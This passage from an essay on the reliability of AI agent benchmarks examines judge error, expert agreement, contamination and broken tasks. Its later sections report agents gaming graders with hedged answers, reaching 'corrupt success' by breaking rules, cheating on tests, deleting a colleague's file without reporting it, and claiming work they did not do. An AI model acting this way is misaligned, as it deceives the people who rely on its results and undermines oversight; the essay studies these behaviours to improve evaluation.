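If errors are independent, a judge with this rate passes a fully correct output with four criteria about 72% of the time (0.92⁴). The average over the whole benchmark depends on how many criteria each task has, which Bennett and colleagues do not report for the revised version. If the spread is the same as in version 1.0, even an agent that did every task perfectly would score only 72% to 74% on average. Yet Gemini 4 Carbon scored 84.2% in November.

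The judge therefore can't be making independent errors on 8.0% of the correct items in the leaderboard runs. Its errors may cluster. If it mistakes a note in brackets for a second answer, it may reject several criteria in the same output, but the agent loses only one pass. In the extreme case, the judge would reject every criterion in 8% of the correct outputs and none in the rest, so 92% of correct outputs would pass. An observed pass rate of 84.2% would then mean a true rate of just over 91%.

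The labelled sample may also contain more borderline cases than the leaderboard runs, because Bennett and colleagues collected the labels to make the judge better at recognizing hedged answers. They also found that newer models generally lost no points for hedging on the revised tasks. If grading errors are independent, a perfect agent would score 84.2% with a false-negative rate of about 4%, half the reported rate.

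Both explanations are plausible. If the errors cluster, the judge's mistakes could account for several points of Gemini 4 Carbon's apparent failure rate, but if the sample was hard, the leaderboard scores could be close to the truth. Marking a random sample of current runs by hand and comparing the whole-run verdicts with the judge's would help to distinguish the two.

Barres and colleagues compared CoworkerBench's judge with two human reviewers and found that it matched their consensus on 97.8% of checks. With an average of 5.7 checks per task, independent errors at that rate would affect about 12% of runs, but the judge reached the wrong verdict on only 8 of 150 runs, or 5.3%. Part of the gap arises because an error on one check doesn't change the verdict if the judge correctly fails the run on another. All eight wrong verdicts were false passes, so CoworkerBench's pass rates may be slightly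 too high, whereas an 8.0% false-negative rate would lower APEX-Agents scores.

### Multiplying validity across the pipeline

Errors can also enter before grading, through the choice of tasks or through simulated people who behave unrealistically. Caban proposes combining three sources of error in one formula:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is how closely the tasks match the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. V₂ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones. V₃ is how well the grader agrees with an independent human standard, corrected for agreement by chance. The correction is needed because if 90% of the outputs were wrong, a judge that failed every output would agree with experts 90% of the time. In Caban's example, a benchmark that loses 30% at the first stage, 20% at the second and 25% at the third keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%, of its validity.

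Caban describes the bound as a conceptual model and "not a proved theorem". It assumes that failures at each stage are independent. Caban does not calculate a total for any real benchmark because V₃ is missing in every case. Fixed scripts grade three of the paper's four benchmarks, so there is no second rater to measure agreement with. A model grades some tasks in the fourth, but nobody has published a comparison of that model's verdicts with human ones.

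The other inputs are weak too. For τ-bench, which tests agents in customer service, V₁ is 0.62 because an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. But Caban's table applies this figure to the retail tasks, which were used to estimate V₂. For OSWorld, a test of computer use, and SWE-bench, a test of software repair, the V₁ estimates come from faults in the grading, as Caban acknowledges. These faults belong to the third stage, so the estimates aren't evidence that losses at separate stages multiply.

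Even with better inputs, the product would be hard to interpret as a correction to a pass rate. V₁ is based on the distance between two distributions of tasks, while V₂ and V₃ are coefficients of agreement, so multiplying them does not give the share of a score that is right. A low V₁ also makes no difference to the score of an agent equally good at every kind of task. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in a pass rate, as they nearly did for the first APEX-Agents judge, but each factor below one lowers the product.

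CoworkerBench illustrates the problem with V₃. Its judge had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.71 with a human reviewer who could not see the judge's marks. Under this model, that would lower the benchmark's validity by 29%. Yet the judge got only about 5% of whole runs wrong, and the agreement between human reviewers was even lower, at 0.61.

Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found no chance-corrected measure of agreement in 26 of them. Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, so the share may be lower across the field. This omission is easy to overlook when the grader is a script, because a script returns the same result every time, but only a comparison with expert judgments can show whether that result is right.

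## When experts write and judge the tasks

Checking a grader against expert judgments works only if the experts are right and other experts would have judged the same way. In benchmarks of professional work, experts usually write the tasks, write the standard of success (a rubric or a reference answer), and judge outputs, either to produce the scores or to check the grader that produces them.

Experts who write a task know where the answer is, so they can easily leave out something a newcomer would need. Those who write the rubric can mistake their own method for the only acceptable one, and those who judge outputs can overlook a serious fault or mark down a style they dislike. In APEX-Agents, the same pool of experts wrote the tasks and rubrics and reviewed them, so a reviewer may well have shared an assumption that the writer forgot to state.

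### Whose standard it is

Mercor found the 256 experts for APEX-Agents on its own marketplace. According to Vidgen and colleagues, they had a mean of 12.9 years' experience and a median of 11. They included former consultants from McKinsey and BCG, bankers from Morgan Stanley and Citigroup, and lawyers from Disney and other Fortune 500 companies. Someone with that much experience knows what a partner expects from an analyst, but may not have built an analyst's spreadsheet for years. The 172 bankers who created the tasks in BankerToolBench averaged 3.4 years' experience, much closer to that of the people whose work the benchmark covers.

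Sun and colleagues found the more than 250 experts for ALE through an advisory committee. Tasks based on the experts' past projects are less likely to be contrived than invented ones, but each expert's own result then becomes the reference. The experts who do the final review also check whether the limits for a pass are too tight or too loose. Experts found through a committee's contacts probably agree more about what counts as good work than people across their field do.

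Selection can continue after recruitment. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) accepted fewer than 10% of applicants to write tasks. OpenAI's researchers read all the early tasks and promoted the experts whose tasks were consistently good to reviewers. The best reviewers then helped pick more reviewers from the same pool. The final standard therefore partly reflects what the researchers initially considered good work in 44 occupations, most of which were not their own.

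Recruiting experts from elite firms tends to make the standard stricter, but it can also bring in those firms' habits. Most of the bankers Lau and colleagues recruited had worked at very large banks or elite boutiques, such as Goldman Sachs and Evercore. One of their criteria requires a slide deck to use a standard blue palette that fits the bank's formatting rules. An agent failed it by using Netflix's red as a main accent color, which a smaller firm might have accepted.

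Lau and colleagues tried to limit such effects by having bankers from several institutions review the tasks. When they also spelled out banking knowledge and formatting expectations in the prompt, the agents' scores improved, so some of the original failures were probably due to unfamiliar conventions. But the agents still made errors that no bank would accept, such as broken formulas and incorrect financial logic.

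### What fresh experts found in 96 tasks

A good way to check a task is to give it to an expert who has never seen it, as Vidgen and colleagues did with 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks. They found minor faults in about a tenth of these. If the 96 were a random sample, the share of all tasks with such a fault was plausibly between 6% and 18%. They then applied the fixes to the rest of the dataset, which would correct recurring faults but not those found in only one task.

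Experts new to a task can also miss an ambiguity if they read the task as its writer did. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a model for a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company mostly with borrowed money. A banker would normally present numbers based on either a median or a mean, not both. But two competent bankers could choose differently, and a rubric that accepts only one value would fail one of them. When Mercor revised the benchmark, the first two of its three expert audits therefore checked whether each task had a single, well-specified answer.

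The 96 tasks also show that experts overestimated how long the work takes. They had estimated an average of 1.70 hours for these tasks, but the people who did them took an average of 1.37 hours, so the estimates were 24% too high. Vidgen and colleagues report an overestimate of 33% because they compare the 1.37 hours with 1.82 hours, the average estimate for the whole benchmark. If the other estimates are off by the same proportion as those for the 96 tasks, the average task in the benchmark takes about 1.47 hours.

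Even 1.47 hours may be too high for an analyst who already knows the project's files. Patwardhan and colleagues give an average of seven hours for GDPval's tasks, based on the experts' own reports. Other experts reviewed those reports, but the times could still be off by a similar amount.

Vidgen and colleagues do not report how many of the 96 attempts met the rubric, so the study provides no human baseline (the result people get on the same tasks under stated conditions). Without one, it is hard to know how far the best agent's score of 24.0% was below a professional's.

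### Getting bankers to agree on a rubric

Writing the grading standard was difficult even within one profession. Lau and colleagues first asked committees of bankers to grade one another's work and some AI-generated work in an open-ended way. Different bankers pointed out different flaws in the same files. The committees struggled to agree on criteria, and their rubrics varied haphazardly between similar tasks.

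Lau and colleagues then gave the bankers criteria drafted by a language model, templates in which they only had to fill in a key value, and targets for the weight of each category. The rubrics became more uniform, but this was partly due to the templates and the senior bankers whose views set the weights, so it is not evidence that all the bankers started with the same standard.

The bankers also compared their own finished work with an agent's before they wrote the rubric. This helped them include mistakes that agents actually make, but the rubric probably covers that agent's mistakes better than a later agent's.

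### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs on which two experts give the same verdict. It can be misleading when most outputs are bad. Suppose two experts separately judge the same 100 outputs:

| | Expert B passes | Expert B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert A passes** | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| **Expert A fails** | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| **Total** | 7 | 93 | 100 |

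They agree on 90 outputs, so their raw agreement is 90%. Yet expert B passes only two of the seven outputs that expert A passes. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for the agreement two experts would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each expert passed the same number of outputs but picked them at random. On average, both would then pass 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049 of the outputs and both would fail 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649, so pₑ is their sum, 0.8698. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698), or about 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

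If the experts had both passed 45 outputs, both failed 45 and disagreed on the other ten, with each expert passing five of those, their raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. Raw agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the share of outputs that passed. In the sample that Vidgen and colleagues used to test their judge, experts marked 28.4% of criteria as met. Two people who each randomly marked that share of criteria as met would agree 59% of the time.

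One drawback of kappa is that it depends on the agents as well as the experts. The same two experts, judging just as carefully, can have a lower kappa on an agent that nearly always fails than on one that passes half the time.

### How often experts agree

In GDPval, experts compare models' work with human work. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They define agreement as 1 minus the difference between two experts' scores, so two experts half agree if one has a preference and the other calls a tie. Agreement averaged 70.8%.

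GDPval does not report kappa, on the grounds that it is less directly applicable to ordered scores, though weighted versions exist for such scores. If the three verdicts were equally common, chance alone would give 56% agreement on GDPval's measure, and 70.8% agreement would correspond to a weighted kappa of about 0.34. The actual kappa depends on how common each verdict was, but the agreement is clearly weaker than 70.8% suggests.

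In a follow-up study, Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human and showed them to other experts, who preferred the model's work in 23% of the new ratings. A single loss is therefore weak evidence about that task. The result doesn't show that GPT-5's win rate was too low, because a second look at its wins would presumably have reversed some of those too. The experts may not always have judged blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

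Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UpBench*, had freelancers mark agents' work on 322 jobs from Upwork. They acknowledge that they did not measure agreement between markers. The eight freelancers they thank came from two broad groups, one for technical jobs and one for everything from accounting to translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 19.9% of the jobs and GPT-5 completed 19.6%, a difference of about one job, which a single different verdict could have erased.

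An agreement figure can also measure agreement between models instead of experts. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) tested agents on building websites from designs and on making explanatory videos and presentations. On the website tasks, they report that weighted kappa between three model judges rose from 0.46 to 0.60 when experts wrote the rubrics instead of a language model. The experts also wrote four rubrics where the model had written eight, so authorship was not the only change.

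Only one human expert judged the websites, so agreement between experts can't be measured. On single runs, the expert and the model judges agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.08 for the finished output and 0.06 for how the agent worked. The expert and the model judges did agree on which of the three main agents was weakest overall, so averages over many runs can be informative even when verdicts on single runs are not.

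For APEX-Agents 1.1, Bennett and colleagues compared their model judge with three people who graded independently. The judge was more accurate than the three were on average, with accuracy measured as agreement with labels from Mercor's research team. The team had also used 1,053 of its other labels to improve the judge's instructions, which gave the judge an advantage in learning how the team distinguishes a hedged answer from a harmless note in brackets. The result is good evidence that the judge applies Mercor's definition consistently, but weaker evidence that it recognizes hedging better than professionals do.

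### How finely a score can be read

When experts disagree haphazardly, their disagreements can cancel out in the pass rate, as a judge's errors can. This is why both experts in the table of 100 outputs arrive at 7%. Disagreement is more serious when one expert is stricter. If expert A would pass 30 of 100 outputs and expert B only 20, the agent's pass rate is 30% or 20% depending on who graded it, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not remove that difference.

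In LH-Bench, one model judge gave Claude Code's work process an average of 3.50 out of 5, while another gave it 2.92. Claude Code led Codex by only 0.11 points overall, and one of the three judges scored Codex slightly higher.

With a written rubric, an expert sets the strictness earlier, when deciding what a complete answer must contain. Even if grading is perfectly consistent, a stricter rubric writer would have produced a lower pass rate from the same outputs. This matters less for comparing agents on the APEX-Agents leaderboard than for interpreting a single score, because the same rubrics apply to every agent. The 84.2% in November is the share of runs that met the rubric writers' requirements, and other qualified writers might have required somewhat more or less.

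### Whether a profession has a single standard

One could object that professional quality has no single standard, so a pass rate measures only how well an agent's work matches the views of whoever wrote the rubric. Some of the best evidence for this comes from BankerToolBench, in which Lau and colleagues asked 21 bankers to rate how close AI-generated work was to something they would send to their boss, on a five-step scale from unusable to sendable as is. When one banker chose one of the better ratings, a second banker agreed well under half the time.

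Benchmark builders can reply that the question was too broad. When bankers marked individual rubric criteria in the same benchmark, they agreed 84.6% of the time, with kappas between 0.69 and 0.82. LH-Bench's model judges showed a similar pattern. Their kappa was 0.67 on whether the agent had properly checked its build, a step that leaves traces in the record, but 0.34 on the quality of the component architecture. Yi and colleagues told their rubric writers to use only criteria that someone could verify within a minute or two, and to avoid words such as "professional" and "high-quality".

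The contrast in BankerToolBench is somewhat exaggerated, because five options leave more room for disagreement than two, and the figure below 50% covers only cases with a better rating. The two experts in the table of 100 outputs agree on 90% of the outputs but on few of the passes. Two bankers who agree on 84.6% of the 150 criteria in an average rubric still differ on about 23. But the kappas for single criteria already correct for chance, so narrow questions do seem to produce real agreement.

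Yi and colleagues write that their rubrics also do not fully capture taste, polish, communication and the back-and-forth of revisions, all of which influence whether a client accepts the work. Lau and colleagues found that, in a blind comparison of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, bankers preferred the model with the higher rubric score 82.6% of the time for accuracy but 51.7% for formatting, which is close to chance. The bankers who designed the rubrics had deliberately given formatting less weight.

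Experts who judge by overall impression also miss things. Many of the bankers in that comparison later admitted they had skipped critical checks, such as whether the key values in a spreadsheet were formulas or typed-in numbers. A spreadsheet with typed-in numbers may look good, but it is useless to a colleague who wants to change an assumption, because the results won't update.

Lau and colleagues also tested how well the rubric predicts a banker's overall verdict. Outputs that scored at least 80% were 3.35 times as likely to be rated acceptable as those that scored less. A second banker was 3.68 times as likely to find an output acceptable if the first had than if the first had not. The rubric therefore predicted a banker's verdict nearly as well as another banker's verdict did. This comparison slightly overstates the rubric's accuracy, because Lau and colleagues chose the 80% threshold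 that worked best on these same ratings. Still, the result suggests that the narrow criteria capture much of what bankers agree on, even if they can't predict what a particular client will want.

The objection is therefore strongest against reading a pass rate as the share of work that any professional would accept, and weaker against the claim that the work met a list of stated requirements. The clarifications that Mercor added to the APEX-Agents project files partly avoid the dispute, because an agent doesn't have to share the rubric writer's preferences, only find them, much as a new employee would look at how colleagues had done earlier work.

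Some criteria are easier for judges to agree on but further from what a client cares about. In LH-Bench, one sign of good planning is that the agent creates a file of the design's reusable colors and styles before building the components. Judges can easily check the order in the record, and the habit probably helps on large projects, but a client who receives a website that matches the design has no reason to care which file came first.

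## Passes that do not show the ability

Even if experts agree on what good work looks like, a pass doesn't always show that the agent can do it. An agent can pass by doing nothing when the correct outcome is that nothing changes, by listing several answers so that one of them is right, by exploiting a weakness in the grader, or by recalling the answer from its training data. Each of these four kinds of false pass needs a different remedy.

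### Doing nothing

Some of the simulated customers in τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, ask for things the company's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, applies the rules and declines, which leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that these requests made up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, and that the grader passed any run on these tasks that left the database unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

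An agent that checked the ticket and correctly refused the change did the task properly, so the 38 points are not false in every agent's score. But the overall pass rate doesn't distinguish this agent from an idle one. If an agent scores 60% on a benchmark where 38% of tasks require no change, it may have passed anywhere from 35% to 97% of the tasks that do require one. Reporting the two groups separately would remove this uncertainty. A benchmark builder can also pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical one that the rules allow, so that an idle agent fails half of these tasks.

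In 2025, τ-bench's graders compared the final database with a reference and searched the agent's replies for required text. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a wider set of checks, including some on the agent's actions and on plain-language statements about the run, but these help only on the tasks that use them. Cao and colleagues also found a few accidental passes, in which the simulated customer confirmed a change and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the change.

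### Reaching the right result improperly

An agent can also reach the correct final state by breaking the rules, which Cao and colleagues call "corrupt success". They ran three agents four times on each τ-bench task and had GPT-5 judge the full record of each run. A pass counted as clean only if the agent followed the company's rules, described those rules and the customer's data accurately, and did what it said it had done. The agent also had to respect the customer's wishes and answer every question.

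| Agent | Tasks | Pass rate | Clean passes | Corrupt share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking by seven points on the ordinary pass rate but trails by eleven when only clean passes count.

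Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline passes the judge had flagged as corrupt and agreed with it on about 94%. They did not do the same for the passes the judge had cleared, so it may have missed some violations, including some by GPT-5 itself.

The figures also count violations other than forbidden actions. Among GPT-5's violations on the airline tasks, 35% were breaches of the rules and 30% were false statements about what the rules are, so GPT-5 probably did something forbidden in only about a tenth of its airline passes, compared with the 27% in the table. An agent that rebooks a flight correctly but misstates the refund policy has shown that it can rebook flights, though an airline would still not want it talking to customers.

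### Hedged answers

In the Kenvue task, an agent that hasn't determined which earnings figure to use could answer that the ratio is either 32.38 or about 15.3. The rubric requires only that the output give the ratio as 32.38, so a judge that applies the rubric literally would pass this answer.

In early July 2026, Bennett and colleagues found that models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers when the environment specified a single one. They called this "scattergunning". Mercor removed or withheld the scores of models that did it.

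Hedging can raise a score a lot. Suppose a calculation depends on two choices with two options each, and the agent has no idea which options are right. It will be right a quarter of the time if it commits to one combination, but it will always pass if it lists all four. Zhu and colleagues had warned about this a year earlier. Their checklist includes a check that an agent can't pass a grader that searches for the right text by listing every possible answer, and τ-bench failed that check.

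In version 1.1, Mercor kept 80 tasks per profession. It put the missing details of ambiguous tasks in the project files instead of the prompts, because professionals rarely spell out every detail of a request. In the third audit, experts checked that these additions were fair. Mercor now tells the agent in its instructions that the files may contain such details, defines hedging, and warns that a hedged answer will receive a zero.

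The new judge, based on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, gives a zero only to the hedged criterion, but under the all-or-nothing rule a single hedge still fails the run. Bennett and colleagues also checked 26,302 runs for software packages that agents tried to use, and installed every package that appeared at least 25 times.

These changes affect scores in different directions:

| Change in version 1.1 | Likely effect on scores |
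|---|---|
| 240 tasks instead of 480 | Depends on which tasks Mercor dropped |
| Clearer information in the project files | Up, mostly for agents that look for it |
| Warning against hedging | Up, for agents that would otherwise have hedged and failed |
| New judge | Down, mostly for agents that hedge |
| More software packages | Up, mostly for agents that rely on code |

Some older models had pass rates over 20% lower under the new judge than under a simpler one, even though their instructions included a warning. Bennett and colleagues do not say whether the 20% means percentage points or a share of the score. The figure compares the two judges on the revised tasks, not version 1.0 with version 1.1.

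No single correction can convert old scores into new ones, because the changes affect agents differently. Suppose agent A scored 50% on the old version, with 15 points from hedging, and agent B scored 45% without hedging. A judge that rejects hedges would lower A's score to 35% and leave B's at 45%. If B also searches the project files more thoroughly, the clearer tasks might add 20 points to its score and only five to A's. A would then score 40%, ten points lower than on the old version, and B would score 65%, 20 points higher, although neither agent had changed. Running January's agents on version 1.1 would not give a general conversion either, because the change in score would depend on the agent.

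### When the task really is ambiguous

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that a noncommittal answer is arguably correct when a task leaves something out. An agent in APEX-Agents can't ask the client whether to use a mean or a median. A consultant in the same position would probably pick one, say so, and perhaps mention the result the other would give.

There is a good case for passing an agent that gives both numbers here, because it has shown that it can do both calculations and, however skilled, it could not have worked out which one the task's writer wanted. An agent that gives only one number passes only if it guesses the writer's preference correctly.

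The argument against accepting both numbers is that the client still has to choose one, and the grader can't distinguish an agent that noticed a real gap from one that didn't read its email. The second kind seems to be common. On version 1.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 searched the project's communications in only about 15% of runs, even though they had been told in the instructions that useful context might be there. Bennett and colleagues report that searching was associated with a 29.7% gain in Kimi K3's pass rate on a task, though part of that gain may come from other differences between the runs.

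Hedging is therefore a fault when the files settle the question, but can be good work when they don't. The problem is mainly with the tasks, and adding the missing information was a better remedy than only penalizing hedges. But the penalty is fair only if the audits found every ambiguity. If 12 of the 240 tasks still had two reasonable readings, an agent that reported both would fail all 12 and lose five percentage points, about twice as much as an agent that guessed.

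A rubric could instead give credit to an answer that commits to one value and states its assumption. The judge would then have to distinguish a useful note from a second answer, which Bennett and colleagues found difficult. Clearly, "32.38, using reported earnings" commits to one value and "32.38 or 15.3, depending on the earnings figure" does not, but "32.38 (15.3 on adjusted earnings)" could be either. Benchmarks such as SWE-CoWork let an agent that notices a gap ask simulated colleagues about it.

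### Exploiting the grader

Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, without completing any of them, because the benchmark did not fully isolate agents from its tests. This does not establish how often agents actually use such weaknesses.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5%. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small gaps between models mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between the highest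 and lowest rates.

It would be a mistake to subtract these rates from a score on another benchmark, such as Gemini 4 Carbon's 84.2% on APEX-Agents, because the opportunities to cheat differ between benchmarks. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also includes harm unrelated to a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

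Cheating also depends heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. These instructions arguably come close to making the tests the goal. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A model with a low cheating rate in Gray Swan's scenarios could therefore cheat much more often elsewhere.

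In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks to measure how cheating affects pass rates. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were false. The lower figure probably understates what the models can do, because some that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

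Stricter instructions reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under the harshest warning, eight models still had passes that involved cheating, and for four models a warning made cheating more common. Some older models also hedged despite the warning against it in APEX-Agents 1.1.

To find these passes, someone, or another model, has to read the record of each run, because the final output may look the same as honest work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a model to search for actions that go beyond a task's scope or that the rules prohibit. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. The US standards agency NIST checked by hand the cases its own tool found, but warns that the tool may have missed others. This may be one reason that, as Kouremetis notes, NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity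 benchmark. NIST was also working with older runs that researchers had collected for other purposes.

The APEX-Agents judge does not check the record of a run, and neither do most of ALE's scripts. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) audited 84 passes by five agents on ALE tasks. They tested whether ALE's own grader would pass the saved output again, whether the answer came from work visible in the record, whether the agent had avoided false claims about its work, and whether the result was stable over five more runs of each task. Only 19 passes (22.6%) met all four conditions.

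The other 65 are not all false passes. Some failed the audit because the grader could not run again on the saved files, and others because the agent didn't pass the task consistently. An agent that genuinely solves a task three times in five has inconsistent results, but those three passes are real. More worryingly, every agent had some passes with no visible work behind the answer, and the rate of such passes varied tenfold between agents.

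### Having seen the answer

A model can also pass because its training data included the task or its solution, a problem known as contamination. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its 500 tasks are real problems from public software projects, and the original fixes are public too.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for contamination. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw memorized details out of the model being tested, which was GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail the responses contained, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem's text for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did this when given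 only the task's ID.

This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not that they passed because of it. A model that remembers the solution to a bug might also be able to fix the bug without remembering it. Stronger evidence comes from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task never mentioned. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter's name and the approximate version of the software that had introduced it.

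Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark. For comparison, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by six points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on the benchmark because gains increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training.

The main defence is to keep tasks private. Sun and colleagues released only about 10% of ALE's 1,490 tasks. Another 1,017 were finished but kept private, and the rest were awaiting checks. The team plans to move private tasks into the public set from time to time and retire old ones, so that training on old public tasks does little to raise a model's score on the current set.

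Private tasks can also help detect contamination. If an agent does much better on public tasks than on private ones of equal difficulty, it has probably seen some of the public ones. But ALE's private pool has a larger share of easy tasks, which could hide such a gap.

Keeping tasks secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the tasks for mistakes, and each rotation of tasks changes the test, which makes scores from different years harder to compare. The secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a model through its developer's servers means sending the private tasks to those servers.

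APEX-Agents 1.1 relies mostly on rules to keep its tasks out of training data. Mercor publishes all 240 tasks with their reference answers, and users must accept terms that forbid training on them. Anyone can therefore inspect the tasks and rerun the benchmark, but the protection works only if developers keep the material out of their training data. Turning off web search prevents an agent from looking up the answers during a run, but the model may still remember them from training. The longer the tasks stay public, the harder it will be to rule out that memorized answers contributed to a high score.

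## What a failed task shows

A failure can be as misleading as a pass. When an agent gives the wrong ratio in the Kenvue task, or gives none at all, the agent may lack an ability, but the tools, the limits, the prompt or the grader could also be responsible. There are at least seven possible explanations, and each one predicts that a different change would turn the failure into a pass. The cases below are invented:

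| Explanation | How it could happen in the Kenvue task | Change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The agent doesn't know how adjusted earnings differ from reported ones. | Explain the difference in the prompt. |
| Poor planning | It rebuilds the valuation model instead of reading off the price. | Supply a plan. |
| Not looking for information | It copies an earnings figure from a slide and never opens the accounts. | Name the file to open. |
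| Tool or environment fault | The spreadsheet tool crashes. | Repair the tool or offer another. |
| Time or step limit | The run reaches 250 steps before the agent answers. | Raise the limit. |
| Ambiguous prompt | The request doesn't specify which earnings figure to use. | Specify it. |
| Unfair test | The reference answer is wrong. | Have new experts do the task. |

One change can remove several obstacles. Naming the right file also saves the agent steps, so if the agent then passes, it is still unclear whether it first failed because it didn't look for the file or because it ran out of steps. Reruns are expensive, so researchers often have a model read the record of the failed run instead. In *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the step that caused a failure, a model judges whether correcting that step would have led to success. This is the right question, but the answer is a prediction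 until someone corrects the step and reruns the task from there.

Repeating the unchanged task is simpler and can help rule out bad luck. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On 19 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a fix in all five runs and every fix failed, which is unlikely to be bad luck alone. The five fixes for a task were much more alike than fixes for different tasks, and Mehta concludes that the agent misread the problem in the same way each time. However, fixes for the same bug would resemble one another anyway.

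An unfair test would produce the same pattern, because it would reject the same correct fix five times. This is a real possibility on SWE-bench Verified. In an earlier audit, OpenAI examined 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of those 138. Mehta also had agents state their understanding of the bug before editing code. This barely changed the results (from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5), which could mean that the misreadings were hard to correct or that some of the supposed misreadings were right.

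### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder coding benchmark, with 1,865 problems from 41 software projects. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The company withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

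An automated filter examined the prompts, tests and models' attempts for 731 tasks and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. In one review of the flagged tasks, investigator agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In a separate review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared, so the audit could have missed faults there. It also doesn't show how often the reviewers would call a sound task broken.

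OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds, three of which cause false failures:

- Overly strict tests demand details of the code that the prompt never mentions.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Misleading prompts point to the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.
- Low-coverage tests barely check the requested feature, so they cause false passes.

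A post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, gives an example of a task that a correct solution must fail. In the software project flipt, a bug made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The benchmark's tests preserve the bug by expecting "false" when they check whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4. The post's author also audited 100 random tasks with help from Claude and found that lenient tests were the most common problem. OpenAI's engineers chose low test coverage, which can let incorrect solutions pass, as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and its agent-based review did so for 4.1%. Auditors therefore agree that many tasks are broken, but disagree on how many faults help agents and how many hurt them.

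### Passing tasks that are broken

The best models' pass rate on the 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This seems impossible if 30% of the tasks are broken, since only 70% are left. Even an agent that solved every sound task would need another 10.3 points from broken ones. In general, if P is the pass rate and B is the share of broken tasks, then

share of all tasks that are broken but passed ≥ P + B − 1.

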